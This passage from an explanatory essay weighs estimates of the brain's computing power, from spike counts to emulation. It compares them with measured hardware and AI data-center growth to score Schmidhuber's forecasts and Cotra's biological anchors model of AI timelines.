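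The fourth method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. If each spike that crosses a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's rate is about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight supercomputers in the comparison had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's computing power would be about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

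But there is no reason to expect the brain to have evolved the same balance of calculation and communication as a supercomputer. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, used a looser comparison with a single graphics chip to estimate 10^14 or less. Carlsmith did not check either calculation.

### How much is probably enough

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He relies mainly on the count of spikes. He finds the arguments that an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is too high more convincing than the arguments that it is too low.

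These probabilities are his own judgment, and he warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. The experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Even if 10^15 is right, the software may be very hard to create, and training it would take far more computing than running it.

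Recent papers often borrow his figure. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10^15 directly, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, multiplies it by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. Because both start from his figure, their rough agreement is not independent evidence. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) draws on other literature and uses 10^16, but treats this as a convention for comparing machines and notes that the question of how much the brain computes "has no canonical answer".

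### Copying the brain's workings

Whole brain emulation sets a harder goal than matching the brain's abilities. An emulation must reproduce the processes inside the brain, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 what this would take at different levels of detail. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible:

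- **Spiking neural network:** The model tracks which neurons fire and how this affects the neurons they connect to. This takes 10^18 FLOP/s.
- **Electrophysiology:** It also tracks the electrical behaviour of each neuron's parts, which takes 10^22.
- **Metabolome:** It adds the concentrations of chemicals in and around the cells, which takes 10^25.

Their most detailed level, the random behaviour of single molecules, would take 10^43 operations a second. Carlsmith points out that the lowest of the three figures, 10^18, does not seem to fit their method, since updating 10^15 elements 1,000 times a second at 10 operations each gives 10^19.

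Emulating a device can take far more computing power than the device itself has. Simulating the currents in a pocket calculator's transistors, for example, takes a huge number of operations for every sum the calculator does. Counting those operations as the calculator's own computing power would overestimate it enormously. Estimates based on emulation could overestimate the brain's computing power in the same way if most of its chemistry only keeps the cells alive and the signals flowing.

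*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes new estimates for two fairly simple models. In one, each neuron is a single point that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. In the other, each neuron has five electrically distinct parts, and its synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. A summary of the report puts the requirement for a human brain at about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, compared with 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for a mouse brain.

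Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that the brain needs to form new memories. A more realistic model of a neuron might need hundreds of parts, which would raise the figure. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives would lower the figure by a factor of 100 or more. For brains the size of a mouse's or larger, Zanichelli and colleagues see computer memory and the connections between chips as tighter limits than processing speed.

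They also say that a lack of data is a more fundamental limit on the models than hardware. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet in 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations. Models can now reproduce some specific behaviours. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. Schmidhuber's forecast does not depend on emulation, since his creative machines would not have to copy people's neurons to match their abilities.

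### What could move the figures

Experts disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Some cite simple models that have worked and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others cite the complexity of living cells and ask for evidence that any of it can be left out. Experiments cannot yet settle how much detail is needed, because nobody can record all the signals that reach a neuron in a living brain.

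#### Neurons that are hard to imitate

The best-known evidence for a high figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so a brain with 10^11 such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor. When these receptors were removed from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

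Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be able to predict a neuron's behavior. Even if the prediction takes a large network, the neuron need not be able to do everything that network can, just as a hurricane can't be used as a supercomputer even though a supercomputer can predict it.

Human neurons may be more complex than those of other animals. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, review models of large neurons from the upper layers of the cortex. Artificial networks of a given depth imitated the human neurons less accurately than the rat ones. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, could produce about 25 separate local spikes at once in the human model, compared with 14 in the rat model. One branch of a human neuron could also respond to either of two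 inputs but not to both together, an operation called XOR. *Of mice and men* (2025) likewise suggests that more complex dendrites may give the human cortex more computing capacity.

These findings show that a neuron can do more than add up its inputs, but they don't necessarily raise the estimate by much. Two or three simple artificial units can together compute XOR. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 operations to add them up and decide whether to fire, counting the decision as ten. If ten branches each process 100 inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, the number of these extra steps cannot exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to a factor of about 11. This argument fails if the model must recalculate every branch each millisecond rather than only when spikes arrive. With 100 to 1,000 branches per neuron,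 that could raise the total by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Other work favours simpler models. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) supports the older picture in which each input affects a neuron separately. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) accepts that single neurons are complex but notes that researchers can usefully treat them as simple on-off units. Populations of neurons represent information together, which suppresses errors by individual cells.

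This kind of redundancy could push the estimate below 10^13, because a machine might not need to model every neuron. A group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals produces the rhythm that drives certain muscles. In simulations, very different synapse strengths and cell properties can produce nearly the same rhythm, so a machine could reproduce it without modeling each cell accurately. Eve Marder, who studies these neurons, told Carlsmith that the biological details also help the rhythm change smoothly, which most models cannot reproduce.

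#### Learning and slower signals

Learning matters especially for Schmidhuber's forecast, because a machine that invents its own tasks has to keep learning from them. In the simplest models, a synapse strengthens or weakens depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each change takes perhaps three to five operations to compute. The usual method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Some biological changes are slow. In one study, adult mice lost and regrew, over two weeks, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny protrusions that hold many of their synapses.

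Carlsmith therefore allows 1 to 100 operations per spike for learning, the same as for transmission. He considers this one of the largest uncertainties, since nobody knows how the brain learns. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles in and out of cells. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so including these adjustments would raise the estimate.

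The brain also uses signals other than spikes. Neurons release chemicals called neuropeptides that spread through groups of cells, but releasing one packet may take several hundred spikes. Glial cells, which are about as numerous as neurons, can also influence signalling, though mostly over seconds rather than milliseconds. Such signals may be essential and still add little to the estimate, because a simulation could change the behaviour of a million neurons by updating one number once a second.

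#### Slow output

Human movement conveys far less information per second than the brain seems to process. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that various kinds of movement convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. This low rate sets no upper limit on the computing behind the movement, because a short answer can take a great deal of computing to find. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of 900 years on one processor core, though the answer fits in a few lines.

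### The estimates compared

Schmidhuber's upper limit of 10^20 operations per second for each brain, spread over 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, allows 100,000 to a million operations per synapse per second. Carlsmith's largest budget for transmission allows 100. Schmidhuber's limit is a demanding threshold for machines because it is 100,000 times the amount that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. At Schmidhuber's rate of a tenfold speed-up every five years, that gap would take 25 years to close. Even a machine that passed 10^20 would be too slow to emulate a brain at the two more detailed levels in Sandberg and Bostrom's list.

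| Estimate | FLOP/s or similar operations | Method | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, scaled by Carlsmith | 10^12 to 10^15 | Edge and motion detection, scaled up | What the rest of the retina's work would cost |
| Newer retina models, scaled by Carlsmith | 10^16 to 10^20 | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | Whether the networks use more computing than the job needs |
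| Spikes, Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | Synapses × firing rate × operations per spike | Whether the omitted biology matters |
| Visual cortex, Carlsmith | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | An image classifier, scaled up | How much of the cortex the task really uses |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 connections × 200 per second | Whether synapses are that active |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Links followed per second, converted at supercomputers' ratio | Whether brains have the same ratio |
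| Emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Simulation at three levels of detail | Which level the brain's abilities require |
| Emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues | About 10^19 | Simulation with fairly simple neurons | Whether the result would behave like a brain |
| Schmidhuber | At most 10^20 | Upper limit for ten billion brains, divided by ten billion | How much less would be enough |
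| Energy limit, Carlsmith | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | Landauer's principle and 20 watts | How close the brain comes to the limit |
| Deep network per neuron, scaled by Carlsmith | 2 × 10^21 | Imitation of one modelled neuron × 10^11 | Whether a smaller network would do |

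## How computing hardware has grown against the forecast

An estimate of the brain's computing power sets a threshold for machines, and their rate of improvement determines when they cross it. Schmidhuber's 2006 rate, a thousandfold per decade, means doubling every year. His 2017 rate, tenfold every five years, means growing 58 percent a year, or doubling every 18 months. The range he gave in Lausanne spans these two rates.

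The slower rate is based on a long record. In the Scientific American essay, he calculated that computing had become about a million billion times cheaper, a series of fifteen tenfold gains, in the 75 years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer.

### Measured price-performance

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, adds up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what the buyers spent. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year after inflation. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent, which includes the rate Schmidhuber gave in 2017 but not the one he gave in 2006.

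Three years is a short record, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives the same average growth. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. Schmidhuber's later rate would have made it 63 times as cost-effective, and his earlier rate about 500 times.

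*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia chips released since 2007 and reports slower growth. The chips' speed with 16-bit numbers rose by 62 percent a year and their prices by 15 percent, so speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year. Adjusted for inflation, that gain would be somewhat larger.

| Rate | Growth per year | Gain over 25 years |
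|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 100% | 32 million |
| Schmidhuber, 2012 | 58% to 100% | 100,000 to 32 million |
| Schmidhuber, 2017 | 58% | 100,000 |
| AI chips per dollar, 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI | 49% | 21,000 |
| Nvidia chips per dollar, 16-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 5,200 |
| Nvidia chips per dollar, 32-bit numbers, Del Sozzo and colleagues | 31% | 900 |

### Precision and memory

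A computer's speed depends on its precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, which many scientific simulations need, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks can work with less precise numbers, so AI chips have moved to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, while the main ranking of supercomputers still uses 64.

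A supercomputer's reported speed depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux, a new US government supercomputer, performs 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10^19 at its peak with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10^19 with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit figure.

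Low precision is probably the fairer basis for a comparison with the brain, since modeling a spike's small effect on a neuron's voltage hardly requires sixteen digits. But engineers cannot keep gaining speed by lowering precision, because going from 16 bits to 4 gives two doublings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out formats below 16 bits and found about half the progress implied by "Huang's law", a popular estimate that mixes precisions.

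A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. In the same data, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, doubled only every 3.4 years. A fast processor may therefore spend much of its time waiting for data.

LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, leads the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack, the ranking's standard test, which solves a huge set of equations. On HPCG, a test that demands much more of memory, it reaches 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1 percent of that speed (TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)).

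Peak speed can also understate progress when memory improves. Epoch AI estimated how many requests from AI agents all the world's AI chips could serve at once. According to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The estimate is theoretical, and in a test with one large model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted capacity.

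Running a brain-sized network also requires enough memory to store it. Schmidhuber's network the size of the human cortex has 100,000 billion connections, which take up 100 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's B300 performs 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, more than Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 for a brain, but it holds only 270 gigabytes, so storing the network takes about 370 of these chips. The memory of Nvidia's best chips has grown by 30 percent a year, and at that rate one chip could hold the whole network in about 2048. Memory per dollar has grown by only about 9 percent a year, so a tenfold gain takes 27 years instead of five.

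### Scoring the dated predictions

The fastest supercomputer of 2006, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s on Linpack. Schmidhuber supposed at the time that this was 1 percent of a brain's computing power, which would put a brain at 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is close to Kurzweil's estimate and about 1/3,600 of Schmidhuber's later upper limit of 10^20.

His earliest prediction came true by the lower figure. He had expected the fastest computers to match a brain by 2015, and the Chinese machine Tianhe-2 reached 3.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 2013. The record had doubled every year since 2006, as he had assumed.

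He also expected that by around 2020 many computers would have substantially more raw power than a brain. In November 2020, the slowest machine on the list performed 1.32 × 10^15 FLOP/s (TOP500 (2020)), so all 500 exceeded Carlsmith's figure, the slowest only narrowly. But the list's combined performance was 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so at most 86 machines could have matched 2.8 × 10^16. The real number must have been much smaller, because the fastest machine alone accounted for nearly a fifth of the total. No machine on the list came close to 10^20.

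Supercomputers were predicted to have 10,000 times the power of a brain in 2031, a millionfold increase on 2006. LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast as BlueGene/L, which makes it equal to 78 brains on Schmidhuber's scale. The record has grown by an average of 57 percent a year since 2006, almost exactly the rate he later adopted, but by only 38 percent a year since 2013. The fastest machine of 2031 will equal about 740 brains if growth continues at 57 percent a year, or about 390 if it continues at 38 percent.

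The largest AI data centers give a very different result. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI's Memphis site of that name can perform 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. That equals the computing power of 78,000 brains, nearly eight times the target, reached five years early.

This comparison sets Colossus 2's 8-bit peak speed against BlueGene/L's 64-bit test result. One way to adjust for precision is to multiply each machine's speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI does when it compares chips. By that measure, Colossus 2 is 980,000 times as powerful as BlueGene/L and equals 9,800 brains, almost exactly what Schmidhuber predicted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives Colossus 2 a third more capacity, which would raise the adjusted figure to about 13,000 brains.

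The table shows how far the result depends on the machine and the brain estimate, without adjusting for precision:

| Machine in 2026 | FLOP/s | Brains at 2.8 × 10^16 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, 64-bit test | 2.2 × 10^18 | 78 | 2,200 | 0.02 |
| El Capitan in California, mixed-precision test | 1.7 × 10^19 | 600 | 17,000 | 0.17 |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit peak | 2.2 × 10^21 | 78,000 | 2.2 million | 22 |

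The prediction is on course to fail if only machines on the TOP500 list count, but including AI data centers makes it roughly correct. The data centers are more relevant to a forecast about learning machines, although a site may divide its chips among many separate jobs.

However, much of their success comes from spending. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the computing power of Colossus 2 quadrupled, and so did its cost, from $9.1 billion to $35.8 billion. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, far faster than the price of computing has fallen. The trend Schmidhuber described in Lausanne was for computing power "per Swiss Franc", so buying four times as many chips does not confirm it.

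### When a chip or a 1,000-dollar computer reaches the brain

If computing power grows tenfold every five years, raising the brain estimate delays the crossing date by

delay in years = 5 × log10(higher estimate ÷ lower estimate)

Hardware would therefore take 25 years to grow from 10^15 to 10^20 FLOP/s at that rate, and 29 years at the measured growth of 49 percent a year.

A single chip passed the lower figure in 2022, when Nvidia released the H100. It performs almost 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. The speed of Nvidia's best chips has grown by 69 percent a year. If that growth continued from the B300 in 2025, a single chip would reach 10^20 operations per second in about 2044.

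The starting point for a cheap computer is the average AI chip sold at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, a dollar then bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits). A thousand dollars therefore bought 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, about a sixth of Carlsmith's figure.

| Brain estimate | Single chip | 1,000 dollars of chips, at 49% a year | 1,000 dollars of chips, at tenfold every five years |
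|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2022 | 2030 | 2030 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 2031 | 2042 | 2040 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 2044 | 2059 | 2055 |

These dates are only for peak 8-bit speed, not the rest of the computer, and they depend on the trends continuing. Epoch AI's confidence interval alone gives a range of 2052 to 2069 for the 2059 date.

The dates for a single chip also assume that buyers will accept ever more expensive chips. The price of Nvidia's best chip has risen by 23 percent a year. At that rate, the 2044 chip would cost about 49 times as much as the B300.

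### Electricity, chips and money

Colossus 2 uses up to 946 megawatts for its computers. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a machine would need 430 watts to reach Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and 43 megawatts to reach Schmidhuber's upper limit, 10^20 FLOP/s. A brain needs about 20 watts. Electricity is therefore no obstacle to matching a brain at Carlsmith's figure, but at Schmidhuber's upper limit each artificial brain would use as much electricity as a large industrial site.

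The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks can draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Data centers of all kinds used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and a government-backed report projects 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists these figures and a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of American adults opposed AI data centers in their area. Opposition has already delayed some projects. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that lawsuits have held up a Utah site planned for up to 9 gigawatts.

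Chips are scarce too. In November 2026, only 27 new machines entered the TOP500, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the total power of the listed machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies' purchases, which have made memory and other components hard to get. The recent slowdown in supercomputers is therefore poor evidence that chip technology has stalled.

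An older slowdown does have a technical cause. For decades, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, so manufacturers could make chips faster without making them hotter. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the 2000s. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* links its end to slower growth in the TOP500 since 2008. Nvidia's chips have since gained speed partly by using more power, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. They have also grown almost as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so Nvidia now joins two pieces together.

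### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI expects the main trends in AI computing to continue through 2030, but its forecasts for individual sites show less steady growth. No data center is likely to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2 in August 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million for that site in late 2028, or about 10^22 8-bit operations per second.

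The New Mexico site is also the largest in Kiplinger's list for 2030, which uses Epoch AI's data. It would have less than five times the computing power of Colossus 2, but if the recent trend of 3.3-fold growth a year continued, the largest site in 2030 would have almost 120 times as much. The list may miss some sites, because a gigawatt-scale data center can be built in about two years and companies may not have announced those for 2030 yet.

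Even so, the recent trend would be expensive to maintain. If performance per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year, spending on the largest site would have to grow 2.2-fold a year. Starting from 35.8 billion dollars in 2026, a single site would cost about 860 billion in 2030. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American builders together would spend 764 billion dollars in 2026. Even if efficiency improved as quickly as it has in Nvidia's best chips, the site's computers would need about 19 gigawatts, more than the 15.7 gigawatts that all 99 sites tracked by Epoch AI have between them.

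Growth already shows signs of slowing. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform to serve 2.2 times as many AI agents per chip as the GB300, compared with an eightfold gain from the H200 to the GB300.

Price-performance matters most for Schmidhuber's forecast, and it has better prospects than spending. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average AI chip sold in late 2025, partly because Google pays production costs while most buyers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Competition could therefore make computing cheaper without any progress in manufacturing. In 2025, AMD's best chip was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit calculations. But cutting prices to the cost of production is a one-time gain, and chips are also running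 out of room to gain speed by using fewer bits per number.

A slowdown would delay reaching the high brain estimate much more than the low one. Suppose the doubling time for performance per dollar rose from 1.7 years to 3.5, or growth of 22 percent a year. A thousand dollars would then buy 10^15 FLOP/s in about 2035, five years later than on the present trend. It would not buy 10^20 until about 2092, near the end of the lifetimes Schmidhuber had in mind for his daughters.

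## Models that turn computing power into dates

Predicting when a machine will think as well as a person requires more than knowing when hardware will match a brain. In 2006 Schmidhuber relied on his conviction that software would keep up. Since 2020 forecasters have built explicit models of how computing power leads to human-level thinking, and their predicted dates have changed substantially.

### Dates from hardware alone

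The oldest method leaves out software. A forecaster takes an estimate of the brain's computing power and extends the trend in computer speed to find the year when computers will reach it. In 1988 Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain by about 2010 and a cheap computer to do so by about 2030. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that a $1,000 computer would match it around 2020.

Moravec and Kurzweil both had reasons to think that better software would follow faster hardware. Moravec argued that robots were clumsy because their computers had about as much power as an insect's nervous system, so their abilities should grow with the hardware. Kurzweil expected neuroscientists to scan the brain in enough detail for programmers to copy its methods.

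The obvious objection, which Schmidhuber took up in Lausanne, is that the software is missing. A supercomputer first passed Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008. It ran simulations of ageing nuclear weapons, but it could not hold a conversation because nobody knew how to write a program that could. The date when hardware reaches Carlsmith's figure isn't a firm lower limit either, since a cleverer design might need less computing power.

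### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked how much computing it would take to train such a system, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had asked how much it would take to run one.

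This changes the software objection. In machine learning, people write a learning procedure, and training produces most of what the system knows how to do. If a good enough procedure exists, the missing software has a price in FLOP, and the forecaster has to work out when somebody can pay it. In Cotra's model that is the first year in which

money for one training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with the methods of 2020

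The right-hand side was hard to estimate because nobody had trained such a system. Cotra used several quantities from biology as guesses, called anchors, and divided her probability among them. The sizes given here are rounded and do not include her adjustments for how efficiently machines learn.

| Anchor | What it measures | FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing one brain does from birth to about age 32 | 10^24 | 5% |
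| Neural network, short horizon | Training a roughly brain-sized network on examples lasting seconds | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting minutes to days | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with examples lasting weeks to years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
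| Evolution | The computing in all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10^41 | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 rather than 10^41. Under either figure, nematode worms did nearly all of the computing because there are so many of them.

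The horizon is the time a learner must act before it finds out how well it did. A network that predicts the next word finds out at once, while someone running a company may wait a year. If a network runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples, training takes 10^30 FLOP when each example lasts one second, 10^33 when each lasts 1,000 seconds, and 10^36 when each lasts a million seconds (about twelve days). Colossus 2, the data center in Memphis, running at its peak speed, would need 14 years for the first and 14 million years for the last.

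Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review. Her median only just fits "a few decades" from 2012.

### A lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with real systems. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, which is almost 32 years, gets through

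10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about a tenth of that. OpenAI trained its successor, GPT-4, on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, the training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty lifetimes.

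Growth then became less regular. Each GPT model before GPT-5 had taken roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before it, which would have put GPT-5 at 10^27 FLOP. But OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) According to Transformer, this was because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into performance, and because a run of 10^27 FLOP might have occupied half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

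Anthropic released its own figure in December 2026. Most of the Claude models that came out that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, its chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Many took far less. So the typical Claude model of 2026 trained on fewer than a hundred lifetimes of computing, if 10^15 FLOP/s is the right figure for a brain. Other brain estimates change the comparison completely:

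| Brain estimate | One lifetime | Lifetimes in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 10,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 100 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 1 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, Schmidhuber's upper limit | 10^29 FLOP | 0.001 |

Models trained on under 10^26 FLOP write software and solve research problems in mathematics, so those abilities did not require 10^30 FLOP, let alone 10^36. The larger anchors in the table are therefore poor guides to how much training computation high ability in such fields requires. They could still be accurate for abilities that take months of practice with real consequences.

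GPT-4 also makes it hard to believe that a human lifetime's worth of computing is enough by itself. Its training used twenty times that much, by Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, but it could not do an ordinary day's office work unaided.

The comparison is much weaker as evidence about how machines learn. A person hears or reads perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, whereas a large language model trains on trillions, so the two can use similar amounts of computing and still differ hugely in how much they learn from each example. The lifetime figure also leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth, and the training figure leaves out failed runs, earlier experiments and the centuries of human work that went into the text.

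### The input that went wrong

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast forward to 2040. Three years later, according to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared the inputs of her model, and of a successor by Tom Davidson, with data that Epoch AI had collected since. The models, which dated from 2020 and 2023, had predicted the data-center boom and were impressively close on spending and the price of computing. But they had assumed that effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

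Most of the error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed was 30 percent a year and Epoch AI measured at 200 percent. Over a decade, progress at 30 percent a year multiplies the effective computing power of a given computer by 14, while progress at 200 percent multiplies it by 59,000.

Cotra based her figure mainly on a single study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous early network, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can tune their methods on a fixed test but can't practise on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. Later work suggested a faster rate, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find, while many remained at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than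 on any other.

Astral Codex Ten puts the distance to be covered at about twelve powers of ten, which would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median date was later than the slower rate implies because she expected growth in spending to slow down. When Crox reran Davidson's model with the new figures, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the method because it matches what many people now expect, but those people might all be wrong, and the forecast can't be checked yet.

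The size of the anchor has little effect on the forecast date by comparison. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, a requirement 10,000 times larger delays the date by less than four years. This is why dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result. It also means that a correct date would be only weak evidence for the anchors.

#### Newer measurements

Threefold a year may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put scores from many tests on one scale to compare models that had never been given the same test. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Anthropic's disclosure is consistent with a high figure. If training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would have reached about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but most Claude models used less than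 half of that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had overestimated the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from algorithms (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report).

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026 and written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor. It charts how well 13 of the company's models predict a fixed body of OpenAI's own code that they had not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent. A model that began producing important mathematical results scored about 0.76, or 47 percent.

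On fixed data, a fall in log-perplexity amounts to compression progress, Schmidhuber's reward for curious machines. Here, though, the researchers choose the data.

The evaluation group METR, where Cotra now works, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities at around 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

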